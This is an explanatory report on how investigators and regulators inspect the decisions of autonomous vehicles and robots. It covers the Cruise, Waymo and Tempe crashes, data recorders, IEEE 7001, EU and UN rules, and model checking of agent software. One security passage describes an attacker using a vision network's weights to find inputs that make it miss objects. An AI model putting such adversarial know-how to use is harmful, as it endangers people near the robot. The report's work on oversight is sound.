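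Most of the scandal that followed was about ordinary video. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, staff planned to play a 45-second recording instead of explaining what had happened. They didn't mention the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the recording. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel, which represented Cruise and its owner General Motors, found no proof that staff had set out to mislead regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) judges the company's dealings with the press more harshly, arguing that Cruise misled the public and at some point began doing so on purpose.

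Smith points out that Cruise also blacked out many paragraphs and figures in the technical annex, and even the number of cameras on the car. Two section titles are missing too. Judging by their position, these sections probably describe how the software interpreted the impact and what it did next. The public can therefore read Exponent's conclusion that the tracker put the woman in the wrong place, but can't check the positions it is based on.

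### Cases from 2026

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus as children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car had first stopped for the bus, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). When other vehicles went past, its software sent a remote human assistant a question about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered no, and the car drove on.

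To a bystander, this would look just like a fault Waymo had acknowledged in December, when it said a software issue contributed to its cars stopping for school buses and then proceeding. The recorded exchange shows that in January a person gave a wrong answer just before the car moved off. It doesn't show why the software needed a person's answer, or whether the car had detected the bus's signals. Finding out would take a record from the perception module, because the exchange contains only the messages passed between the software and the person.

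Outside observers, however, exposed the wider problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, after a media report of an incident in Atlanta. Austin's school district also reported five incidents in November, after Waymo issued a software update to fix the problem.

A Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports that the software had detected the child and braked heavily. The article presents this as a conclusion, but NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing. Video could confirm the braking, but only the car's own records can establish when it detected the child.

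Recorded data also may not show why a system failed to respond. In its final report, NTSB (2026) describes two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. BlueCruise is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to pay attention. According to the recorded data, neither the drivers nor BlueCruise braked or steered in the moments before impact. This is consistent with either sensors that missed the stopped vehicle or software that detected it and dismissed the detection. The board identified the lack of federal requirements for data recording as a safety issue and called for requirements covering crash data and automatic crash notification.

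### An event data recorder for robots

In Tempe and San Francisco, investigators relied on data recorded by the companies' own systems. The roboticist Alan Winfield had already argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, and that operating an autonomous system without one should be illegal. Later that year, he and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka set out the proposal in a paper, calling the device an "ethical black box". It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant parts of its internal state. Winfield and colleagues later called this recording essential, because investigators need to know the events leading up to an accident and, ideally, details of the robot's internal decision-making.

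In 2022 Winfield, Jirotka and two co-authors published a draft open standard for data recorders in social robots, which interact closely with people and include care robots and robot toys. The recorder can be a physical device or software. It securely stores time-stamped sensor data, motor commands and the robot's control decisions, so that investigators can examine near misses as well as accidents.

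A log along these lines for the waste-store rover might look like this, with invented values and a few extra fields suggested by the two collisions:

```
HEADER        rover 02 | software 4.1.7 | map 12 | clock synchronised 13:58:00
14:07:31.150  radiation     0.8 µSv/h (limit 50)
14:07:31.200  camera        image 88412 captured
14:07:31.264  perception    drum 0.95 | obstacle 0.87 | unknown 0.31, rejected (cut-off 0.50)
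14:07:31.270  tracker       object 57: obstacle, 30 images, 2.0 m ahead, 0.2 m left
14:07:31.281  localisation  aisle 3: 0.58 | aisle 4: 0.39 | elsewhere: 0.03
14:07:31.290  agent         new belief: obstacle between A and B (object 57)
14:07:31.292  agent         plan "route blocked" | drop goal B | adopt goal C
14:07:31.420  planner       route 1: cost 41, sent | route 2: cost 58 | route 3: prohibited
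14:07:31.425  controller    left wheel 0.30 m/s | right wheel 0.12 m/s
```

An investigator can rule out radiation as the reason for the turn, because the reading was far below the limit. The agent's response also followed from its belief. The weak point is localisation, which gave a 39% probability that the rover was in a different aisle. If it was, the obstacle may not have been between A and B. A log of messages alone would not show this uncertainty.

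The header identifies the map because a mistake in it, like Cruise's mislabelled lane edge, can be in place long before an accident. The software version is recorded because anyone rerunning the decision needs the same code. The camera has its own entry so that investigators can tell how old the image was when the agent acted on it, which here was 92 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters at the rover's speed, but a car at 44 mph would have travelled nearly two metres in that time. The modules also need a common clock. If the tracker's clock ran 50 milliseconds ahead of the agent's, the log would show the agent abandoning B before the tracker had reported the obstacle.

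Winfield's group also designed staged accidents to work out how people should investigate a robot. In one scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders around the room. The robot should have called for help but didn't. Volunteers play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigation team, who have to find out whether the robot caused the fall, made matters worse, or only failed to raise the alarm. The organisers can know the true cause and compare it with what the team concludes from the recorder and the interviews, which is rarely possible after a real accident.

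### Storage, privacy and control

A text log of ten 100-byte lines, written 30 times a second, takes up less than a gigabyte over an eight-hour shift, while a single high-definition camera produces more than five terabytes of uncompressed images. Compression saves space, as does writing an entry only when something changes, which is how the published Tempe timeline works. Keeping only the last few seconds saves even more, but a designer then has to guess how far back investigators will need to look. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules stored between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact. A window like that could cover the whole Tempe sequence from first detection, but it would have missed the Cruise car's first detection of the pedestrian, 38 seconds before the car hit her.

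Large recordings also take time to retrieve. Cruise had a 14-second clip within minutes of the collision, but the clip ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. The 45-second video became available nearly five hours after the collision, and no employee received a notification until the rest of the data finished uploading four hours after that. By then, Cruise had given the press an incomplete account.

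Images are the most useful evidence for checking a perception module, but also the most intrusive. Recording them raises few privacy concerns in a nuclear store, but a care robot would have to record someone's home, and possibly the person undressed, ill or distressed. Leaving out the images would protect that person's privacy, but investigators would then have to trust the robot's description of the room.

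Privacy concerns can also keep evidence from people who need it. According to employees whom Quinn Emanuel interviewed, Cruise's chief executive wanted to show the press only four seconds of video, to spare viewers the sight of the pedestrian's injuries. The concern may have been sincere, but the clip would have shown the Nissan's part in the accident and left out the robotaxi's. It would be better to preserve the whole recording and restrict who may open it.

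The maker usually controls the data from the start. In San Francisco, Cruise gave the police the 14-second clip, and in return they let the company take the car back to its own premises instead of impounding it. Exponent then worked from information that Cruise supplied, and says it can't guarantee that the information was accurate or complete. In Tempe, NTSB compared some of Uber's data on the vehicle's motion with data from the Volvo's own modules, and the two agreed. It couldn't check the labels and predicted paths this way, because the Volvo modules didn't record them.

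An engineer can make later tampering easier to detect by chaining the entries together. For each new entry $r_i$, the recorder calculates a short code from that entry and the code before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

$H$ is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code that changes unpredictably if the data change at all. If someone alters or deletes an old entry, all the later codes stop matching. The maker could still recalculate the whole chain, so someone outside the company has to hold a recent code for comparison. This protects the log only after the robot has written it, and the codes will still match if the software never recorded the rejected candidates or recorded them wrongly.

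Even a complete and accurate log may not explain why a module produced its output. The Tempe data show that the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, but not which features of her laser-scan data led to that label. In the rover's log, the agent's entries give a partial reason, but the perception entry contains only scores. Storing all the network's activations wouldn't explain those scores either. If the recorder has kept the image and the maker provides the network's weights, an investigator can run the image through the network again with different parts covered, and see which of them make the obstacle's score fall below 0.5.

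## What do standards and laws require designers to disclose?

The investigators in Tempe and San Francisco could study the cars' internal records because Uber and Cruise had chosen to keep them. The law is requiring more documents and records, and several more duties take effect in 2027 and 2028. But most of these duties concern documents about the whole robot or records of what its modules send one another. Only a few cover what happens inside a module, and the clearest requirement of that kind is in a voluntary standard.

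| Instrument | Whom it binds | From | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021 on transparency | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | March 2022 (publication) | The reasons for a robot's decisions, at level 4 for investigators |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 on driverless vehicles | Makers seeking EU approval | September 2022 | The signals between modules, and the reasons for some recorded events |
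| UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving | Makers seeking approval in countries that apply it | End of January 2027, unless too many countries object | Mainly the whole vehicle, plus recorded data |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Makers of machines sold in the EU | 20 January 2027 | Data on safety-related decisions, for some machines |
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk AI | December 2027 or August 2028 | General logic and training data, with source code as a last resort |
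| Nuclear principles and European aviation guidance | Nobody directly | 2021 onwards | Individual modules, including learned ones |

### The levels in IEEE 7001

The IEEE standard covers any system that makes its own decisions, from driverless cars to chatbots. IEEE (2022) lists it as active and offers it for free. The standard divides the people who need information into five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An assessor awards a level after a yes-or-no check of whether the system has the property that level requires. The scales are independent, so a robot can score 4 for investigators and 1 for users.

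Winfield and colleagues explain that the working group set level 1 at what well-designed robots already had in 2021 or could easily add. The higher levels go beyond normal practice, and nobody then knew how to meet a few of them. For users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive version of it. At level 3, the robot can explain what it has just done, as the waste-store rover does through its explainer. At level 4, it can also answer questions about what it would do in another situation, such as its owner falling over. The draft does not define level 5 for users.

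The investigators' scale is about records. Each level includes everything in the levels below it:

| Level | What investigators get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the situation around the robot before and during an accident, which they can play back |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | High-level decisions as well, in a log that follows an open or industry standard |
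| 4 | The reasons for those high-level decisions |
| 5 | Tools from the designers that help to visualise the log |

These are Winfield and colleagues' abbreviated definitions for robots, based on the draft standard. The final standard kept the structure. *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, an article from IEEE's standards arm, describes five levels for each of the same five groups. It also criticizes the recorders in driverless cars for showing only what went wrong, not why, which is roughly the difference between levels 2 and 4.

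An engineer could build a level 2 recorder for the rover without changing its decision-making software, by copying the data sent from the sensors and to the wheels. Level 3 adds decisions, such as dropping waypoint B and adopting C. In a ROS robot these often travel between nodes as messages, so the recorder can still work from outside the agent. Level 4 adds the reason, which here is the agent's belief that an obstacle lies between A and B. This belief is part of the agent's internal state. Winfield and colleagues point out that logging reasons requires access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's API (the set of commands and data it offers to other software) normally doesn't provide.

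Even level 4 covers only the reasons for a robot's high-level decisions. The rover could meet it by logging the obstacle, without recording its 39% chance of being in a different aisle. In the Tempe crash, a level 4 log would have had to record why the software held back the brakes. Assessors might disagree about whether it would also have had to record the changing labels, which could count as part of the reason for not braking earlier or as ordinary perception data.

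A company can use the standard to assess a finished robot or to write a specification for a new one. Winfield and colleagues illustrate assessment with RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot that runs on remote servers. The toy reaches level 2 for every group except the general public, where it reaches level 1 by announcing that it is a robot. The score for investigators is based on the designers having added a data recorder after a risk assessment found that the toy didn't have one, and would be 0 without any recording device.

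A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a decent manual and no recorder would qualify. This very low threshold is hard to reconcile with the standard's general principle that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did (en-standard.eu, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*). Winfield and colleagues accept that calling a system "compliant" without further detail is misleading, and want companies to report the level for each group.

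There is little sign so far that companies have adopted the standard. Winfield and colleagues suggested judging its success by its use on real systems and by whether it leads to standards for particular fields, such as vehicles and healthcare. Their own worked examples are fictional, and IEEE lists no further standards or active projects from the working group. IEEE SA links the standard to a certification programme called CertifAIEd, which covers transparency among other topics, but that doesn't show that anyone has certified a robot against the standard's levels.

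### Justifying a lower level

The other worked example is a specification for a new robot vacuum cleaner. nextVac, a fictional company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes, wants to sell the new model to hospitals, clinics and care homes. Before designing it, the company decides what each group of stakeholders needs. Users get a manual and an interactive guide. Certifiers get a simulation of the robot and descriptions of how it works and how the company tested it. Lawyers get level 4, which includes complete audit trails of the company's quality and ethics procedures.

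For investigators, nextVac chooses level 3, which means the robot will log its high-level decisions but not the reasons for them. The company justifies stopping there on the grounds that the robot needs only a limited number of behaviours and doesn't learn. Winfield and colleagues consider it valuable that the specification requires designers to explain why they don't need a higher level. An outsider can then challenge the explanation.

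The first reason is weak, because the rover also has few behaviours and yet a single turn can have several different causes. Suppose the hospital robot stops across a doorway at night and a patient trips over it. A level 3 log would contain the decision to stop, but an investigator would have to infer whether the robot had detected a person, lost its position or reached the end of its route.

The second ground is better. If the software is simple and doesn't change with experience, an investigator can feed the logged inputs back into the same version and reproduce its decision. This requires nextVac's cooperation, because the investigators' scale doesn't require it to hand over the software. The argument is also weaker if the robot has a trained camera network, even one that stopped learning in the factory, because replaying the decision wouldn't explain it. The company could make a stronger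 case from the robot's low speed and weight, which limit the harm it can do. Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing levels based on an ethical risk assessment, which nextVac plans to do, but only after writing this first specification.

### Driverless vehicles in the EU

The EU's rules for driverless vehicles are binding and go into much more detail about modules. To sell a vehicle model, a maker needs official permission, called type-approval, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what the maker must show to get it. The regulation covers vehicles that work in a defined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between hubs, and cars that park themselves. An amendment in force since March 2026 removed the limit on how many self-parking vehicles a maker can get approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules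 pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

The 2022 text requires the maker to supply a diagram of the driving system, including perception, mapping, positioning and decision-making. The maker must explain what each unit does and identify the signals that link it to the others. It must also list every input variable with its working range, and describe how each one affects the vehicle's behaviour. This is easy for a wheel-speed sensor, but for a camera feeding a neural network, the maker can say only in general terms what the images are for, since nobody can describe how each pixel affects the steering.

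The regulation's definition of a "unit" limits how much designers must disclose. A unit is the smallest division of the system that the assessment considers, and assessors identify, analyse or replace it as a single entity. They may therefore treat a module as a black box as long as they know what it does and what it exchanges with neighbouring modules.

The fault tests follow the same approach. Assessors simulate a fault in any individual unit by applying the output signals that the faulty unit would produce, then check how the vehicle reacts. For the rover, this would mean replacing the perception module's real output with a false "aisle clear" message and checking whether the governor stops the wheels. The test is useful because assessors can see whether the rest of the robot copes with a particular error without waiting for perception to make it. But they have to think of the error themselves,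 and the test doesn't show how often perception makes it or why.

The maker's own hazard analysis must also cover the decision-making process behind the vehicle's manoeuvres and situations in which the vehicle misinterprets its surroundings. The approval authority spot-checks whether the analysis is logically argued and whether the maker has built what it describes.

The Commission says it asks for documents as well as tests because these systems are complex. Another reason may be that no maker could drive far enough before approval to show that its system meets the regulation's safety target. That target, which a footnote gives as indicative, is one death per ten million hours of operation. By the $3/n$ rule, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to support that figure with 95% confidence. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly four times what Waymo's driverless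 cars had covered by February 2026.

Once on the road, the vehicle must record 17 kinds of event, including a detected collision, a failure, a lane change and the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop. Each record includes the time, the position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason for the event. This is the closest the regulation comes to level 4 of the IEEE standard.

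Under these rules, the Cruise car would have recorded the collision and perhaps a manoeuvre to the side of the road, with a side impact as the reason. That entry would have led investigators to the collision detector, but they would still have needed Cruise's own data to learn that the tracker had estimated the pedestrian's position incorrectly. The required record would have done almost nothing to explain the Tempe crash, because none of the 17 events concerns detecting, labelling or predicting the path of an object. The clock also needs to be accurate only to within a second, whereas in Tempe the software's label for the woman changed several times in little more than a second. The record must, however, preserve the order of events that share a time.

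The regulation also limits what an investigator can download with the standard crash record. For at least the last 30 seconds before the crash, the download must include the types of event and the time between them. It must leave out dates, clock times and anything else that identifies the vehicle or its user, and it need not include the reasons for the events. Other EU and national laws determine who can obtain the full record.

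### The UN regulation on automated driving

A UN forum that sets vehicle rules approved its first regulation for fully automated driving in June 2026. The regulation was still a draft in the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. It becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News (2026) had wrongly reported that it would enter into force in about a month. The agreement has 62 members, so 13 objections would block the regulation. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the members took part in the June vote and all of those supported it, so a block is unlikely.

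The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, whose members include Japan, the UK and the EU, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that members of the 1998 agreement may write the rules into their national law. The vote therefore changes nothing for a Waymo car in Austin until US regulators act.

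The regulation mostly judges the vehicle as a whole. The vehicle must drive itself at least as well as a competent human driver would, and makers must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules site GlobalAutoRegs, includes minutes in which Japan's representative explains that the regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on how the maker manages safety, on monitoring after sale, and on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. A maker can support that argument with evidence from inside its modules, and how much it includes depends largely on what it needs to persuade the authority.

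The rules on recorded data come closer to covering individual modules. Automated vehicles must store safety-relevant data in a data storage system for automated driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, describes this system as a log of time-stamped flags that investigators can use to reconstruct how the vehicle behaved, for instance whether it followed the correct procedure when it had to stop.

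Flags like these record actions, but in February 2026 the group drafting the rules also agreed on definitions for "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate proposal would require vehicles to keep images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, which would have been long enough for the Tempe crash. A list of detected objects is an output of the perception module, and an investigator with matching images could check it without the maker's help. The forum amended the data-recording specifications again before the June vote, so the final requirements may differ from these proposals.

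### Machinery and the AI Act

The rover isn't a road vehicle, so the Machinery Regulation applies if its maker sells it in the EU after 20 January 2027. Most of the regulation concerns familiar dangers such as crushing and electric shock, but Annex III also contains a duty that concerns the robot's internal decision-making. This duty covers control systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy. Where software performs a safety function in such a system, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decision-making process, and the maker must ensure that this data remains available for one year.

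The data serves only to demonstrate that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements, and only after a national authority has made a reasoned request. This provision gives an injured worker no right to the data. The regulation also doesn't specify how detailed the record must be, so the rover's maker might log that the governor stopped the wheels because the scanner detected an obstacle, but leave out the classifier's scores. It is also arguable whether a network that stopped learning before delivery still counts as self-evolving.

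Under the same annex, an autonomous machine of this kind should also, where relevant, tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. This resembles level 3 for users in the IEEE standard, except that the explanation comes before the action.

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers a wider range of systems. Its main duties apply to high-risk AI, which includes certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI that performs a safety function in a product that an outside body must assess. Robots mostly fall into the second category. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation on the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, how the software components feed into one another, and where the training data came from. From this, a regulator could learn how the rover's perception network was developed and what role it plays, but not what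 it computed at a particular time.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how the system works. For most robots, the Act doesn't list which events to log, and the article doesn't expressly require logs to include reasons or internal states. Article 13 requires that the organisation using the system can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, and override or stop it.

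More information doesn't always serve these purposes. Article 14 warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. An operator who hears a fluent explanation for every turn the rover makes may stop watching the aisle.

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. The 2024 text applied the Act directly to machinery, so makers faced two overlapping sets of safety requirements. To reduce this overlap, the Omnibus shifted AI requirements for machines towards machinery law, so the Machinery Regulation is likely to matter more for a robot like the rover.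 The Act already largely did not apply directly to road vehicles and aircraft, because the EU regulates them through separate laws.

### Nuclear sites and aircraft

Nuclear regulators have asked for more transparency than the general laws require, but mainly as advice. The 2021 RAIN white paper, which has co-authors from the UK regulator, recommends making autonomous components, not just the finished robot, as transparent and verifiable as possible. In 2024 the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published joint principles on AI, which also leave existing legal requirements unchanged.

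Such advice can still affect what designers do. A UK nuclear operator has to justify the safety of its activities to the regulator, and a designer who ignores a paper that the regulator's staff helped to write should expect questions. But "as transparent as possible" is open to interpretation. If the best available detector for damaged drums is a neural network, the operator can argue that a more transparent one would not do the job. Under the RAIN paper's approach, the network should presumably then have as small a role as possible.

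Aviation guidance comes closest to addressing how a learned module works internally. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more independent systems for later. It separates the explanations that engineers, certifiers and investigators need from those that a pilot or controller needs during operation. Applicants should choose and document methods for explaining the learned component's outputs. The system should be able to indicate the level of confidence in those outputs, and should record enough data for people to explain its behaviour afterwards.

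EASA's paper is guidance, and in November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal provisions. The guidance is easier to follow when a system suggests a runway to a pilot, who has time to consider it, than when a robot has to brake at once. Indicating confidence also takes more than showing a score. The 0.87 that the rover's network gave the obstacle is useful to an operator only if about 87% of detections with that score are real.

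### Trade secrets and security

Makers object to disclosing source code, training data and network weights because these are expensive to produce but very cheap to copy. The usual response is to give access to regulators but not to competitors. Under the EU's driverless vehicle rules, the maker files a short description with its application and gives the authority a fuller set of documents. The maker keeps the confidential hazard analysis but must make it available for inspection, for example at its engineering offices. The European Commission requires both the fuller documents and the confidential material to remain available for ten years after production of the model ends.

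Under the AI Act, an authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to check that the system complies, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. Officials must then protect the maker's trade secrets. The Machinery Regulation also lets authorities obtain safety-related code or programming logic through a reasoned request.

Confidential access deals with most of the commercial objection, but the public has to trust that the inspectors were competent and looked in the right place. Visiting inspectors also depend on the maker's engineers to guide them through the material. An authority can't give reasons for a request if it doesn't know there is anything to request. After the San Francisco collision, a right to request the collision detector's records would have been little use to officials who hadn't heard about the dragging. Automatic reporting of certain events,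 with a minimum set of data, would depend less on the maker's candour.

Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of transparency is often the first line of defence. Someone who obtained the weights of the rover's vision network could test millions of patterns, without going near the nuclear site, to look for one that makes it miss a drum. The rover's logs would also reveal its routes and the layout of the store.

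Keeping a weakness secret helps only until someone discovers it, and it hides the weakness from independent experts who might have reported it. Winfield and colleagues suggest that makers can disclose how they protect information without disclosing the information itself. For instance, a maker can state that it encrypts a rover's logs and let an assessor verify this, while keeping the key secret. This works well for encryption, which should remain secure even if everyone knows the method. It is less helpful for a vision network, because its weaknesses are in the weights. Letting only a few trusted assessors examine the weights may be the best available compromise.

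Another answer to both objections is to require disclosure in proportion to risk. The AI Act's high-risk category is based on this idea, and Winfield and colleagues likewise expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels of transparency than others. A music recommender, for example, doesn't need an accident recorder. But someone has to estimate the risk before the robot has much of a track record, and that is usually the maker, which also bears the cost of disclosure. As the hospital vacuum cleaner example shows, a plausible sentence or two can easily justify a lower level of transparency.

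Applying the idea to individual modules also helps. For the waste-store rover, a certifier might ask for the governor's full source code, since it is short and ultimately determines whether the wheels turn, and let the maker keep the classifier's weights private. The code wouldn't show how often the camera network and the scanner miss the same pallet. To measure that, the certifier needs both modules' outputs for the same set of obstacles, which the maker can provide without disclosing the network itself.

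## How can the reasoning of a decision-making module be inspected?

The decision-making module is the easiest of the rover's modules to inspect because people wrote its rules. An engineer can read those rules or run a program that searches everything they could lead to. An operator can ask for the reasons behind a decision or watch the plan on a screen while the rover works.

### One obstacle, three rules

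While it runs, a BDI agent repeatedly updates its beliefs with new information, chooses a plan that fits its beliefs and goals, and carries out the next step of that plan. Once the agent has chosen a plan for a goal, the goal counts as an intention. A belief is only an entry in a list, such as `blocked(b)`, and may be false.

Sensors output numbers, but the agent's rules need plain statements. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a satellite controller in which a separate program converts one into the other, for example a drop in fuel pressure into the statement that a thruster is broken. The rover would need something similar to turn "obstacle, 2.0 metres ahead, 0.2 metres left" into "the way to B is blocked". Someone has to decide how close to the route an obstacle must be to block it, and anyone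 who reads only the agent's rules won't see that distance.

The three rules below are made up for the rover and written in a simplified form of GWENDOLEN, the agent language Dennis and colleagues use in their examples.

```
1  +!visit(W)   : { ~B blocked(W), ~B near_drum(W) }  <-  move_to(W)
2  +blocked(W)  : { G visit(W), B next(W, V) }        <-  -!visit(W), +!visit(V)
3  +at(W)       : { G visit(W) }                      <-  take_reading(W)
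```

Each rule starts with a trigger, followed by conditions in braces and then the steps to carry out. A plus sign means the agent gains a belief or goal, a minus sign means it drops one, and an exclamation mark means the item is a goal. `B` stands for "believes", `G` for "has the goal" and `~` for "not". `W` and `V` can be any waypoints.

Under rule 1, an agent that gains the goal of visiting a waypoint drives there unless it believes the way is blocked or the waypoint is too near a drum. Under rule 2, it switches to the next target on its list if the way to the current one turns out to be blocked. Under rule 3, it takes a radiation reading when it arrives.

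Suppose the rover is on its way to B, and C comes after B on its list. One obstacle then sets off this sequence:

| Step | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `blocked(b)` joins the beliefs | Perception reported an obstacle on the route |
| 2 | Rule 2 applies, with W = b and V = c | The agent has the goal `visit(b)` and believes `next(b, c)` |
| 3 | The agent drops `visit(b)` and adopts `visit(c)` | These are the steps in rule 2 |
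| 4 | Rule 1 applies, with W = c | The beliefs include neither `blocked(c)` nor `near_drum(c)` |
| 5 | The agent sends `move_to(c)` to the motion planner | This is the step in rule 1 |

Reading the rules closely reveals two problems. First, rule 1 treats the way to C as clear because the list has no entry marking it as blocked, but that entry would also be missing if no sensor had checked in that direction. Second, if C is blocked as well, rule 2 still swaps the goals, but rule 1 no longer applies, so the agent sends no new command. The motion planner then keeps trying to carry out the old command to drive to B. Adding a `stop` command at the start of rule 2 would fix this second problem.

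With three rules, a person can find such a gap by reading. With a few hundred that interact, reading is not enough.

### Searching every run of the program

In model checking, a computer searches through the ways a program could run. Usually an engineer writes a simplified model of the program for the computer to search, so the result is only useful if the model matches the program. The model checker AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) avoids this problem by running the agent's actual program. It is built on a special version of the software that runs Java programs, which records each point where a run could continue in more than one way, then goes back and tries the alternatives. In every state it reaches, AJPF can look up the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions.

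The agent also needs inputs, so Dennis and colleagues list every statement that the surrounding code could send it. They replace the robot's sensors and surroundings with a small program that picks a random subset of this list each time the agent acts, and AJPF checks every possible subset. If the rover's agent could receive four statements (B blocked, C blocked, B near a drum, C near a drum), there would be $2^4 = 16$ combinations after every action. One of them has both ways blocked and no drum nearby, so the search would reach the case where `stop` is missing. AJPF would report the problem only if someone had specified a property that the rover violates by continuing towards B.

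One of the simplest properties in the paper concerns a car with adaptive cruise control. Whenever the agent accelerates, it must believe that it is a safe distance from the car in front:

$$\Box(\mathbf{A}_{car}\,\text{accelerate} \rightarrow \mathbf{B}_{car}\,\text{safe})$$

The box means "at every moment", $\mathbf{A}$ refers to the agent's latest action, and $\mathbf{B}$ refers to its beliefs. AJPF looks for a reachable state in which the agent has just accelerated and "safe" is not among its beliefs. It found none, even though the inputs included odd combinations that a faulty sensor could report, such as a driver braking and accelerating at the same time.

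The satellite study is a harder test, because the team had written the software without verification in mind. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation. If a fuel line to one of its thrusters breaks, the agent can switch to a second line. Ground stations can only talk to a satellite in low orbit for 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so the agent has to deal with most faults alone. The team ran these checks on a dual-core laptop:

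| What the agent will eventually believe | Faults that could occur | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| That it is holding its position, if switching lines always repairs the thruster | A break in one thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| That it is holding its position, or that a thruster is broken | Breaks in any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

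All three results assume that the agent receives a flight plan when it asks for one, and the first two also assume that carrying out the plan brings it into position. Dennis and colleagues call the method very slow. They wanted to prove the second result for all three thrusters, but the search became too large to finish in a reasonable time. The number of states doesn't reliably predict how long a check takes. A check on the agent that leads the formation took over an hour with only 3,333 states, because some states take much more reasoning to generate than others.

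Model checking found errors in the satellite software that simulation and trials on test hardware had not exposed. As a result, the team added plans for situations such as a thruster breaking again after a successful repair, or a report of a break arriving after the agent has given up on the manoeuvre.

The search also doesn't cover new information that arrives during a decision, such as a fault report. To keep the search manageable, the team assumed that reasoning takes no time, so new information arrives only when the agent acts. AJPF checks "the actual program" only if the robot runs the program being checked. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, had to rewrite a robot's Python controller in Java before they could check it.

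### A proof about beliefs

If the radar misses the car in front, the cruise control agent can believe that it is safe, accelerate and hit the car without violating the property. The proof covers what the agent chooses given its beliefs, but those beliefs may be false because other modules can pass on their errors.

Dennis and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. They argue that nobody can exhaustively verify a robot together with the real world. A proof that appears to do so must contain assumptions about the world, and these tend to be hidden in the model, where even its creators may overlook them. Dennis and colleagues prefer to prove something narrower about the agent and then add the assumptions explicitly.

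In a search-and-rescue example, a robot looks for a trapped person on a grid of nine squares. AJPF proves that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. Together with three assumptions, this implies that the robot will find the person: the robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square, it is always in the square where it believes it is, and the person stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the robot and the person could keep missing each other. A rescue team can judge whether that assumption is reasonable without reading any code.

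Stating a property correctly is also harder than it looks. The robot in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* has a component that simulates each available action, scores the outcomes for people and the robot, and rules out the worse actions. The robot moves around a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, while two people walk towards the hole. It can make them turn aside by getting in their way. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its own target, but could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

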